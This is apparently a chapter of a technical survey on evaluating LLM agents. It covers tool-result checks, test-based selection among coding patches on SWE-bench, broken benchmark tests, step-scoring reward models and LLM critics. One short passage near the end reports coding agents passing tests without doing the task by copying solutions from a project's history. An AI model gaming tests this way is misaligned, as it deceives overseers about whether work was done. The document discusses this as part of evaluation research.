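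Once the call has run, the harness can read its error code. A command normally returns zero if it finished without an error, and a web service returns 200 if it handled the request. These codes are coarse. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that one code can cover several commands, so a non-zero code may come from a failed test, a broken environment or an unrelated command in the same action.

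An exit code of zero can also be misleading, because a run that skipped the important test may still return it. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that the harness store the name and result of every test. They report that an audit called UTBoost changed the verdicts on 64 patches in one benchmark and 79 in an overlapping one just by fixing the programs that read test logs. In an early benchmark of PHP bugs, the patched PHP interpreter helped determine whether its own tests passed.

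A timeout doesn't show whether a tool call succeeded. If `book` times out, the hotel may or may not have taken the payment, and an immediate retry could pay twice. The harness should treat the result as "unknown" and look for the booking before it tries again.

### A hotel search that returns the wrong date

Suppose the agent searches for a hotel from Thursday, 10 December. One hotel is full that night, and the search tool substitutes the hotel's next free dates.

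```json
{"call":   {"tool": "search", "kind": "hotel", "city": "Lisbon",
            "check_in": "2026-12-10", "nights": 2},
 "result": {"status": 200, "retrieved": "2026-12-05T09:14:00Z",
            "hotels": [{"name": "Hotel A", "city": "Lisbon",
                        "check_in": "2026-12-11", "nights": 2,
                        "price": 210, "currency": "EUR"}]}}
```

Everything in the result is true. Hotel A does have a room for €210, but from Friday.

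| Test | What it examines | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | The call has a city, a valid date and a whole number of nights | Pass |
| Arguments against the request | The call asks for Lisbon, 10 December, two nights | Pass |
| Trial run | The search runs and changes nothing | Pass |
| Error code | The status is 200 | Pass |
| Type | The price is a number and the check-in is a date | Pass |
| Range | The price is between €20 and €2,000, and the date is in the future | Pass |
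| Freshness | The tool retrieved the price less than ten minutes ago | Pass |
| Result against the request | The room is for 11 December, not 10 December | **Fail** |

Only the last test catches the error, because the others don't compare the returned date with the requested one. If the result contains no date, the test should return "unknown", and the agent should open the hotel's page to find the date.

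Without this test, the error would also distort the rest of the search. The trip checker bases its estimates on the cheapest hotel, which would appear to cost €210 instead of €240. The €390 flight would then pass the budget rule with an estimated total of exactly €600, although no hotel for the right nights is cheap enough.

The result has to be compared with the user's request as well as with the call. If the planner had misread Thursday as 11 December and searched for that date, the result would match the call, but both would have the wrong date.

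### Confirming that the world changed

After a call that is supposed to change something, the harness should confirm the change with a separate query. Once `book` returns, for example, it can look up the reservation in the hotel's system and compare the name, dates and price with the request. This catches a booking that failed despite a success message, and it shows whether a timed-out payment went through.

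The confirming query would also reveal a reservation for Friday, but only after the agent had paid for a non-refundable room. It therefore can't replace the earlier comparison of dates.

### Using tests to choose among patches

A coding agent can run its finished code before anyone accepts it, so tests can also serve as the evaluator in best-of-N selection among patches for the same bug. Most research of this kind uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Hidden tests, which the agent can't use for selection, determine whether the chosen patch solved the problem.

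A project's existing tests can show that a patch has broken something that used to work, but they usually can't show that it has fixed the bug it targets, because tests that caught the bug would have revealed it earlier. A model can write extra tests to check the fix. A good test fails on the old code and passes once the bug is gone.

Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, compared these tests with a learned scorer. Their 32-billion-parameter planner made 26 attempts at each problem. A second model, trained to write tests, produced scripts of ten tests each. The program kept the patches that passed the most existing tests and ranked them by how many new tests they passed. The learned scorer, a 14-billion-parameter model, ran no code. It read the record of an attempt and estimated the probability that the attempt had succeeded.

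The hybrid method keeps only the patches with the highest learned scores, then adds each patch's learned score to its test score. The test score is a whole number and the learned score lies between 0 and 1, so the learned score only breaks ties between patches that pass the same number of tests.

| Method of choosing | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt, no choice | 34.4% |
| Learned scorer | 42.8% |
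| Existing and model-written tests | 43.7% |
| Learned scorer and existing tests | 47.4% |
| Learned scorer, existing and model-written tests | 51.0% |
| Oracle | 64.4% |

The hybrid of model-written tests and a learned scorer found a correct patch for 79% of the problems where one existed, compared with 68% for tests alone. The two evaluators fail in different ways. On most problems, fewer than a fifth of the tests distinguished the best correct patches from the best incorrect ones, so many patches tied. Some tests never triggered the bug, and others crashed on correct code. The learned scorer can separate tied patches, but it relies partly on what the agent wrote about its own work. When it was given only the patch, the share of problems solved fell from 42.8% to 37.6%.

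Adding tests improved the hybrid's result more than adding patches. Raising the number of patch attempts from 16 to 21 increased the result from 47.6% to 48.4%, while running the test-writing model five more times instead increased it to 49.3%, usually at a lower cost.

Choosing among patches can use more tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, than writing them. *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar hybrid for DeepSWE-Preview, an open coding agent. Sixteen attempts at a problem used about 850,000 tokens, and choosing among them used another 1,035,000. About 80% of the tokens used for choosing went to the learned scorer, which had to read every attempt. *LatentSift* replaced the scorer's first pass with a filter that uses internal values the planner has already computed while writing each attempt. The filter discards half the attempts, and the scorer reads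 only those that remain after the tests. This reduced the tokens used for choosing to 392,000. The share of problems solved rose from 59.3% to 60.1%, a difference of only about four problems, so the clear benefit is the reduction in tokens. Developers can use the filter only with models they can run themselves, because it needs access to the planner's internal values.

Bahrami and colleagues managed without a learned scorer. They ran Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, eight times on each problem, and each run produced a patch and its own tests. The program then ran every run's tests on every run's patch. For patch $i$, the score is

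$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}\left(0.3\,B_{ij} + 0.7\,R_{ij}\right)$$

Here $B_{ij}$ is the share of run $j$'s bug tests that the patch passes, and $R_{ij}$ is the share that it passes of the tests selected in run $j$ to protect existing behaviour. The researchers gave the second group more weight because they considered breaking working code the worse mistake.

| Method of choosing | Problems solved, of 500 |
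|---|---|
| Single run, average | 339 |
| Each patch judged only by its own run's tests (estimate) | 346 |
| First patch in order of size | 362 |
| Each patch judged by all runs' tests | 376 |
| Oracle | 408 |

A run's own tests were almost useless for choosing among patches, probably because the agent had already revised its patch until it passed them. Tests from the other runs led to correct choices on 30 more problems. The program chose a correct patch for 92% of the problems that at least one run solved. Much of that success came from the planner, because all eight runs solved 234 of these problems and any choice would have been right. On the other 174, the program chose correctly 142 times, or 82%.

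This approach required eight times as much patch writing and 21,635 test suite runs, about 44 per problem. In 304 of the 495 problems, at least two different patches still tied for the top score, and the program chose the shortest.

Swapping tests can also improve the tests. In *TEX*, Gokul, Bansal and colleagues (2026) had four copies of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 write tests and patches, then showed each copy the results of running its work against the others'. A test that every patch fails is probably too strict, and a patch that fails most tests is probably wrong. An agent that sees only its own results can't tell whether the test or the code is at fault. One round raised the share of successful tests from 77.4% to 84.1%, three rounds raised it to 84.4%, and a vote among the four copies raised it to 86.4%, at 12 times the cost of one agent. The success rate for fixing bugs rose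 much less, from 57.8% to 59.8%.

Agents may not solve more problems by writing more tests as they work. In the 5,000 agent runs that Chen and colleagues analysed, GPT-5.2 created test files for 2.4% of problems and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Prompts that encouraged or discouraged new test files changed the number of problems solved by at most 13 of 500 for any of the four models tested, a difference that may be due to chance. The files contained more commands that print values than checks that could fail, so the agents were often using them to see what the code did.

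Choosing patches by written criteria can work better than choosing them by tests. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), a model wrote either tests or a list of criteria for judging patches. With 16 attempts per problem, using the criteria instead of tests raised the share of problems solved from 33.6% to 40.6% for one Qwen3 planner and from 49.0% to 54.2% for another.

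### Tests that accept wrong code

A test covers only the cases its author thought of. *SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes tests that never run the changed code from tests that run it but don't check the behaviour that matters. Both lead to false acceptances, which limit what further attempts can achieve.

Wu and colleagues collect several measurements of this problem. The PatchDiff audit ran all of the projects' own tests on 877 patches that had passed the selected tests in SWE-bench Verified, and found that 68 (8%) were wrong. The stricter tests in SWE-ABS rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches (20%) that had previously passed. Some of those rejections may be mistaken. Before the main experiment, the SWE-ABS researchers had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 problems because the tests required behaviour specific to the reference solution.

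### Tests that reject right code

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem. It found that 11.3% of the 300 software problems in SWE-bench Lite had flaky tests, which can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code. Some of these tests occasionally rejected the reference solution. Two problems involved Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a patch that didn't sort the items passed only when they happened to come out in the expected order.

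The other case was CodeContests, a collection of programming puzzles. Of the 122 puzzles with known Python solutions, 35 had tests that rejected at least one solution listed as correct. Some puzzles allow several right answers, but the tests accepted only one. Other tests used inputs that broke the puzzle's rules, such as a zero where the description required a positive number.

Newer benchmarks have similar faults. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but it means that at least 82 of the 500 problems have such tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, are broken.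 An independent audit in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable, partly because some tests require the exact class names that the original programmers chose.

These faults make the absolute scores on SWE-bench Verified, including those for R2E-Gym and Kozuchi, less reliable. Comparisons between selection methods are more trustworthy because each study evaluated all its methods with the same hidden tests.

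A developer can detect flaky tests by running them several times on the same code. If the results differ, the verdict should be "unknown". Overly strict tests are harder to find, because they give the same wrong verdict on every run. Running the tests on several different solutions that people have accepted will reveal some of the overly strict ones.

### Tests that repeat the planner's misreading

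If the planner incorrectly resolves "Thursday" to 11 December, it may write a test that requires check-in on that date, and Hotel A will pass. The test runs independently of the planner, but its expected answer comes from the same error.

Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which models wrote patches for 449 software problems and a separate program used a model to write the tests. Among the patches that passed these tests, 21.8% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33.0% of GPT-4o's failed the hidden tests. The models then revised their patches using the results.

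| Planner | Passed before revision | Of these, wrong | Passed after revision | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | 50 | 251 | 64 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 58 | 198 | 71 |

With revision, Claude produced 8 more correct patches but also 14 more wrong ones that passed the tests. For GPT-4o, the increases were 9 and 13. The experiment doesn't show how many of these wrong patches passed because of misreadings and how many because the tests covered too little. Either way, a test used to guide revision is weaker evidence about the final patch than one the planner has never seen.

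Current models write better tests, but these tests are still unreliable for judging patches. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran model-written tests on 82,579 patches for 619 problems, after removing problems whose bugs models could easily reproduce. The last column counts a problem only if the tests reproduced the bug and classified every patch correctly.

| Model that wrote the tests | Right patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected | Problems with no errors |
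|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 50.2% | 88.6% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.2% | 83.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.8% | 85.9% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.5% | 74.1% | 5.5% |

Such tests can still help a planner choose between patches. If half of its patches are correct, the odds rule implies that about 83% of those that pass tests by Claude Opus 5 would be correct. This figure is rough because the rates are averages over very different problems. It also assumes that the planner can tolerate losing a third of its good patches.

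One of the problems concerned the web server Caddy, which failed to start when a setting listed more than one address. The tests written by GPT-5.6-sol correctly failed on the old code and passed on the reference solution. However, they did not check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, and so accepted a patch labelled as incorrect. They also required an error when the setting was empty, and so rejected a patch labelled as correct. The bug report mentioned neither requirement; the official testers had added the first and the model the second.

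Tests from several runs help only if the runs misread the request differently. Gokul and colleagues warn that swapping tests corrects nothing when every agent misses the same kind of bug. Where possible, the expected answer should therefore come from a source other than the planner. For the trip, a calendar function can convert "Thursday" into a date, and the agent can show that date to the user before it pays. Agents also sometimes pass a test without doing the task. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes models that copied solutions from a project's history. The agent should therefore have no access to the tests or their answers.

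## Training a model to score intermediate steps

No program can decide whether some steps are wise, and an agent takes many such steps, like opening a particular web page or looking for flights before hotels. A developer can train a model to score these steps. The meaning of the scores depends on the labels the model learns from.

### Three meanings of a step score

A score can estimate whether a step is correct, how likely the task is to succeed after it, or how much the step changed that likelihood. In reinforcement learning, $Q(s,a)$ is the chance that the planner completes the task after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is its average chance before it chooses an action. The difference, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is the advantage. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) calls $Q$ the promise of a step and $A$ its progress.

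The three meanings can disagree. The table uses invented chances of success for the trip agent.

| Step | Correct? | Chance before | Chance after (promise) | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the €390 flight | Yes: lands in time, costs under €600 | 50% | 0% | −50 points |
| Repeat a hotel search after choosing the €340 flight | Yes | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Search with an invalid airport code and get an error that lists the valid ones | No | 50% | 60% | +10 points |

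A model trained to score steps for correctness would give a high score to a purchase that ruins the trip and a low score to a failed search, even though the agent learned something from the search. If the model were trained to score promise instead, it would rate a repeated search above the failed one, although the repetition achieved nothing.

A step's promise is the value of the state it leads to, and its progress is that value minus $V(s)$, the value of the state it starts from. The two scores can rank steps differently only when the program compares steps from different states, as beam search does. Candidates from the same state share the same $V(s)$, so subtracting it doesn't change their order.

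### Labels and losses

**Human marks.** People can mark each step as right ($y = 1$) or wrong ($y = 0$). The scorer gives a probability $q$ that the step is right, and training reduces the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -y\ln q - (1-y)\ln(1-q)$$

For a step scored 0.9, the log loss is 0.11 if the step is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, consider human step labels too expensive for long agent tasks. A language model can do most of the labelling instead. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, used one to label the steps of data-analysis agents. People checked 100 of its labels and found 86 correct.

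A program can also estimate $Q$ by letting the planner finish the task many times from the same point. If 4 of 16 of these rollouts succeed, the estimate is 25%, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75/16}$, or about 11 percentage points. That is too imprecise for many comparisons. If one step leads to success 30% of the time and another 40%, the worse step will get the higher estimate about 22% of the time with 16 rollouts each. Reducing the standard error to 5 points takes 75 rollouts per step, or 1,500 for a 20-step plan.

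The scorer then learns to predict the estimate $\hat{Q}$ by minimizing the squared error, $\frac{1}{2}(M(s,a) - \hat{Q})^2$, where $M$ is its score. Some methods simplify the label to 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise. With 16 rollouts, a step with a 5% chance of success gets a label of 1 more than half the time, and steps with chances of 20% and 80% almost always get the same label.

Rollout labels depend on the planner as well as the step. If a correct step leads to a hard subtask that a weak planner completes only 2% of the time, there is a 72% chance that all 16 rollouts will fail. In that case, the step gets the same label as a hopeless one. A scorer trained on such labels could steer a stronger planner away from a step it could have used. Rollouts also require a way to return to the same state, so they don't work after an irreversible action.

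**Temporal-difference estimates.** These need only complete runs, because the scorer's own later scores help to label earlier steps. In the version that Xi and colleagues use, the target for step $t$ is

$$\hat{Q}_t = M_{t-1} + \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k \delta_{t+k}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma M_t - M_{t-1}$$

Here $M_t$ is the score of step $t$, and $r_t$ is the reward, which is zero until the task ends. The constants $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ reduce the weight of later changes in the score. The last step's target is the actual result.

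Suppose a four-step run succeeds, and the scorer gave its first three steps 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. With $\gamma = 1$, $\lambda = 0.95$ and the result, 1, replacing the fourth score, the score changes at steps 2, 3 and 4 are +0.1, −0.2 and +0.6. The target for step 2 is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.95² × 0.6, or about 0.95. If the run had failed, the target would have been about 0.05. In a 20-step run, the last change has a weight of about 40% in the target for step 2. Targets for early steps in long runs therefore depend more on the scorer's estimates, which are poor at the start of training.

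**Pairs.** It is often easier to say which of two actions is better than to give either a number. The usual loss for a better action $a^+$ and a worse one $a^-$ comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons:

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(M(s,a^+) - M(s,a^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

If one action scores 2 points higher than another, the predicted probability that it is better is 88%. Adding 10 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so training teaches the scorer to rank actions but not to detect when all of them are bad. A developer who wants to reject bad steps needs other labels to set a score threshold.

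### AgentPRM's promise and progress

Xi and colleagues add a second term to the squared error, so that the scorer also learns how much the value should change between steps:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(M_t - \hat{Q}_t)^2 + \beta\big[(M_t - M_{t-1}) - (\hat{Q}_t - \hat{Q}_{t-1})\big]^2$$

AgentPRM is trained with two penalties, one for errors in each step's score and one, weighted by $\beta = 1$, for errors in the change between consecutive scores. Suppose the targets for two consecutive steps are 0.5 and 0.7. A scorer that gives 0.6 and 0.8 is off by 0.1 each time but gets the progress right, so it incurs only the first penalty. One that gives 0.6 and 0.6 has errors of the same size but shows no progress, so it incurs both. After training, AgentPRM still gives each step a single number, its estimated promise.

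The researchers argue that rewarding progress as well as promise encourages useful detours. For example, an agent that has to log in before posting a comment must first leave the page where the comment belongs. Removing the progress term lowered performance in their tests. But an accurate estimate of promise would already give the login step full credit, so the progress term probably helps by correcting inaccurate estimates. The formula for progress assumes that an action always has the same result, which isn't true of a live website.

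The tests covered shopping on a simulated website (WebShop), following instructions in a grid world (BabyAI) and crafting items with Minecraft recipes (TextCraft), with 90 to 100 tasks each. The planner, Qwen2.5-3B, was first trained on 300 example runs. In the beam search below, the program kept eight partial runs and tried eight actions from each. The outcome scorer was trained only to judge complete runs, while the value scorer was trained on individual steps, each labeled with its run's final result. BabyAI figures are average rewards, and the others are success rates.

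| Method | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| Search with outcome scorer | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Search with value scorer | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Search with AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The lead on WebShop is large, but the lead over the value scorer on BabyAI could easily be due to chance. With the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, the outcome scorer's WebShop result fell from 19.5% to 8.0% as the beam grew from two partial runs to eight, while a single attempt solved 30.5%.

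Rollout labelling also used more tokens than temporal-difference labelling, 1.9 times as many on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI. Even so, search with the scorer trained on rollout labels reached only 70.5% on WebShop and 88.3% on BabyAI. The rollout method used the any-success label, which may partly explain the lower scores.

### Web-Shepherd's checklists

In *Web-Shepherd*, Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) built a step scorer for web agents from human demonstrations. Trained annotators wrote tasks and carried them out on real websites, and ten reviewers removed vague tasks and runs they couldn't reproduce. Language models then proposed other actions at each step. Rules filtered out alternatives that would also have worked, such as clicking a search box before typing instead of typing straight away. This produced about 40,000 pairs of better and worse actions.

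The scorer first writes a checklist for the task. At each step, it writes feedback on the proposed action and then judges every item as "Yes", "In Progress" or "No". An item's score is the probability of "Yes" plus half the probability of "In Progress", and the step's score is the average over all items. For the trip, suppose the items are a suitable flight, a two-night hotel, a total within budget and a completed booking. If their scores are 0.95, 0.40, 0.10 and 0, the step's score is 0.36.

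Training used the ordinary language-model loss, which is the negative log-probability of each token of the feedback and verdicts in the training data. A version trained with the Bradley–Terry loss did worse, especially on websites unlike those in the training data, because it made little use of the checklist.

Kim and colleagues tested the scorer on 165 WebArena tasks. The planner proposed five actions at each step, and the agent carried out the one with the highest score.

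| Evaluator | GPT-4o-mini as planner | GPT-4o as planner |
|---|---|---|
| None (no search) | 23.6% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini with a checklist | 24.2% | 26.7% |
| Web-Shepherd, 3 billion parameters | 32.1% | 37.0% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 34.5% | 39.4% |

A small trained scorer helped a planner that was probably much larger, while the untrained GPT-4o-mini made the stronger planner worse. The 3-billion-parameter version also cost about a tenth as much to run as GPT-4o-mini. Its errors included checklist items for features the website didn't have, such as a filter.

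A later scorer writes out principles and reasoning before comparing actions. *WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this 7-billion-parameter model beat GPT-5 by 9.1 percentage points on a benchmark covering four web environments. In search on WebArena tasks, it beat the best earlier web scorer by up to 7.2 points.

### Learning without known outcomes

All these methods need demonstrations or a signal that shows whether the task succeeded. Mendes and Ritter (2025), in *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search*, trained a scorer of states without either. Their method, self-taught lookahead, rests on the idea that a model can judge a page better after seeing where its links lead:

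1. A search visits many states, and the planner tries several actions from each.
2. The current scorer rates every resulting state and explains its rating.
3. The highest of these ratings, multiplied by a discount factor, becomes the new target for the state before.
4. The program writes the best action, the state it led to, the explanation and the target value as one text.
5. The scorer learns to produce this text from the earlier state alone.

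During the search, the trained scorer predicts the best next action and its result before it gives a value, so the agent doesn't have to visit the predicted pages. This is risky because nothing outside the model corrects its ratings. If it overrates a page, taking the maximum value passes that error back to the previous page.

With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the planner and Llama-3.1-8B as the scorer, training the scorer on 50 WebShop tasks raised the success rate on 500 new tasks from 26.4% to 36.6%. An untrained GPT-4o scorer reached 40.6%. In these figures, a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. In a smaller test, most of the gain came from training on the explanations. Training on the target values alone raised success from 30% to 34%, while training on the full text raised it to 42%. Repeating the process brought no further gain on WebShop, which Mendes and Ritter attribute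 to the difficulty of predicting more than one step ahead.

Oh and colleagues avoid training a scorer altogether. They compare a planner that has been through reinforcement learning with an earlier version of the same model:

$$A(s,a) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the trained planner gives an action, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability the earlier version gave it. With $\beta = 1$, an action whose probability rose from 10% to 30% in training scores $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, and one whose probability fell from 10% to 5% scores about −0.7. The training objective includes a penalty for moving away from the earlier version. Oh and colleagues prove that this score equals the advantage if the planner solves that objective optimally, which real planners do only approximately.

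Using the ratio to choose among eight attempts by Qwen3.5-9B gave an average success rate of 62.1% across four agent benchmarks, compared with 54.7% for a random choice, 54.9% for the better of two trained scorers made for mathematics-style reasoning, and 67.5% for an oracle. The gains came mainly from two benchmarks. On the other two, the chosen attempts did no better than a single attempt in which the model always took its most likely next word. The method also needs both versions of the model, and most companies don't release the earlier one.

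### Unfamiliar tools and states

A scorer that works on one kind of task may be useless on another. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ToolPRMBench* with 984 pairs of right and wrong actions from four tool-use benchmarks.

The wrong actions came from two kinds of sampling. In offline sampling, a model received the correct history up to some step and proposed the next action. If that action differed in substance from the reference, it became the wrong half of a pair, so each pair isolates a single mistake. In online sampling, a model attempted the whole task, and another model found the first wrong step in each failed run and proposed a correction. These pairs include histories that no correct run would produce. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 then voted on whether the supposedly right action was better, and their verdicts matched human judgment in 96 of 100 sampled cases.

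All four scorers built for mathematics or web browsing averaged below 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Web-Shepherd, one of the four, averaged 49.2%. Of the seven open-weight models, only Qwen3-14B averaged above 55%, at 63.0%. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached about 75%, but both helped filter the pairs, which may have raised their scores.

In one pair, the user wants some files copied to another folder. The wrong action passes full file paths to a copy tool that accepts only files in the current folder, and the right action changes to the files' folder first. Both actions fit the request, so scoring them correctly requires knowledge of how the tool works.

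Li and colleagues also trained three scorers from Qwen3-4B, using pairs of actions from two of the benchmarks. They trained the first to name the better action, and the second to write out its reasoning before choosing, using GPT-5-mini's reasoning as examples to imitate. They trained the third by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each correct choice. The table shows each scorer's accuracy, averaged over the two benchmarks in each group.

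| Scorer | New pairs from the training benchmarks | Benchmarks left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 34.0% | 64.9% |
| Trained to name the better action | 62.7% | 51.6% |
| Trained with copied reasoning | 70.4% | 56.0% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 79.0% |

On the unfamiliar benchmarks, the two supervised scorers scored 20.4% and 13.6% lower, in relative terms, than the model they started from. Reinforcement learning produced a relative gain of 21.8%. That gain comes from a single training run on a small model, and Zhang and colleagues found reinforcement learning alone unstable across websites. They got better results when the scorer first learned from written reasoning.

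These accuracies matter for search. When Li and colleagues used different models to choose among eight candidates, the models with higher benchmark accuracy brought larger gains, and those below 50% often made the results worse.

Even on familiar tasks, search can reach states unlike those in the scorer's training data. That data usually comes from ordinary runs, but a search follows the branches with the highest scores and so reaches states that ordinary runs rarely visit. A new planner can cause a similar mismatch. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) notes that developers who train a planner against a scorer have to retrain the scorer often as the planner changes, and that a scorer may miss wrong steps just because the solution has a different format.

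The most direct remedy is to label states that the search has visited and add them to the training data. Another is to train several scorers and combine their scores pessimistically, for example by taking the lowest. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that this fails when all the scorers make the same mistakes, and reports that scorers built on separately pretrained models work better together than copies of one model.

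### Penalties for useful exploration

An agent that opens an unknown data file may guess a column name, get an error, read the real names and continue correctly. Qiu and colleagues collected such steps from runs that ended with the right answer. General-purpose step scorers often scored them as low as fatal errors, so a search would have pruned runs that were about to succeed. Web-Shepherd similarly gave a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the information the agent needed.

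The same general-purpose scorers also missed silent errors, in which the code runs but the result is wrong. In one case, an agent reported that it had drawn a 5.5 km risk zone on a deforestation map, and the scorer approved the step even though the zone was missing from the image.

Qiu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter scorer, DataPRM, to address both problems. It can run its own code and inspect files before scoring a step. Its labels have three levels: 1 for a correct step, 0.5 for an error the agent can recover from, and 0 for an error that leads to a dead end. The table shows the share of data-analysis questions answered correctly when each method chose among attempts by Qwen3-235B.

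| Method of choosing | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 34.7% | 37.1% | 38.0% |
| Mathematics scorer, 72 billion parameters | 30.2% | 31.3% | 29.1% |
| DataPRM | 37.1% | 39.8% | 40.9% |

With 16 attempts, DataPRM reached 39.8% without the middle label, only about one point less than with it. Testing the label by choosing among finished attempts probably understates its value, because a low score for one exploratory step only lowers an average. In a search over partial plans, a low score can remove the whole branch.

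A scorer's mistakes matter more in a search than in training. *PRO-CUA* (2026), a method for training agents that operate computers, uses a step scorer for rewards. Training averages over many scores, so it tolerates some errors, but when an agent chooses among candidate actions, one scoring error can lead it to pick the wrong one.

### Reading a plan as a graph

Some errors lie in the connections between steps. For example, a plan might create a poster and a chart, then send each image to the tool meant for the other. Each step looks reasonable, so a scorer that judges them separately may accept them all.

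*GNNVerifier* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents a plan as a directed graph. Each node is a tool call with a description of its purpose, and each edge shows that one call follows or depends on another. A graph neural network, which repeatedly updates each node using information from its neighbours, then scores the plan as a whole, the risk that each node has the wrong tool, and the risk that each edge has a missing step.

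The labels come from deliberately damaging correct plans. A program swaps a tool for a similar one, deletes intermediate steps or merges several steps into one. It keeps the input and output types matching, so a simple type check wouldn't find the damage. The program records each change, and these records identify exactly which nodes and edges are wrong. The target for the whole plan is $e^{-c/\tau}$, where $c$ measures the severity of the damage and $\tau$ is a constant, so an intact plan gets 1 and a plan with $c = \tau$ gets 0.37.

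Training has two stages. The first uses a cross-entropy loss to fit the whole-plan score to its target, and a ranking loss that penalises the network unless less damaged versions of a plan score higher than more damaged ones by some margin. The second uses cross-entropy losses to train the scores for nodes and edges.

If a plan scores too low, a language model may replace tools at risky nodes or insert steps at risky edges. The program keeps the new plan only if it scores higher. Hao and colleagues compared this with VeriPlan, which they set up as a constraint checker that finds mismatched connections and prompts the model to fix them. The table shows how often GPT-4o's plans exactly matched the reference plan, with 500 test requests per set.

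| Task set | No correction | VeriPlan | GNNVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model pipelines | 34.2% | 34.8% | 43.8% |
| Multimedia editing | 49.6% | 51.6% | 58.6% |
| Everyday services | 72.8% | 72.8% | 78.8% |
| UltraTool (larger tool set) | 36.8% | 42.4% | 42.8% |

Exact match is a strict test because it counts any other workable plan as wrong. The network also learned from about 2,700 reference plans per set, which VeriPlan didn't need.

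When the researchers replaced GNNVerifier's graph network with an ordinary network that could not pass information between steps, the feedback often made plans worse. On AI model pipelines, plans by GNN4Plan, an existing planner that already uses a graph network, had a match rate of 41.2% without correction. Correction with the ordinary network lowered the rate to 33.0%, while the full GNNVerifier raised it to 43.8%.

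## Asking a language model to criticise a plan

A critic call is the easiest evaluator to build because the developer writes a prompt instead of rules or training labels. Researchers disagree about how well it works. In 2023, GPT-4 approved many of its own invalid plans, but later models did much better with a critic that had to check every action in turn.

### Choices in the critic's prompt

A critic can check a plan only against the facts in its prompt. For Blocksworld, these are the rules, the starting state and the goal. For the trip, they are the user's request and the search results. Adding the planner's own notes is risky because if the planner wrote that a hotel has a lift, the critic may treat this as a fact. The critic prompt in *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) therefore restricts the evidence to original observations. It also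 marks which steps have already run and which are still proposals.

The critic can judge one step at a time or a whole plan. A step critic described in *CAST* (2026) rejects any action that invents information, breaks a rule or uses the wrong tool, and it explains each verdict. A critic that reads the whole plan can also find conflicts between steps, but if it only rejects the plan, the planner doesn't know which step to change. *Trajectory-Level Speculation* avoids this by prompting the critic to keep the longest valid beginning of a draft and redirect the rest. The trip agent could then keep the €340 flight and replace only the hotel.

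A verdict is enough to stop a loop, but ranking candidates requires a score. An explanation can guide a revision if it is correct.

The program can also call the critic several times and count the votes. Suppose a critic accepts 90% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, and its errors are independent across calls.

| Rule for accepting a plan | Good plans accepted | Bad plans accepted | Effect on the odds ($t/f$) |
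|---|---|---|---|
| One call accepts | 90% | 20% | × 4.5 |
| Two calls both accept | 81% | 4% | × 20 |
| At least three of five calls accept | 99% | 6% | × 17 |

Two calls work almost as well as five here if the planner can tolerate rejecting more good plans. In practice, extra calls help less than this suggests, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes from one call to the next.

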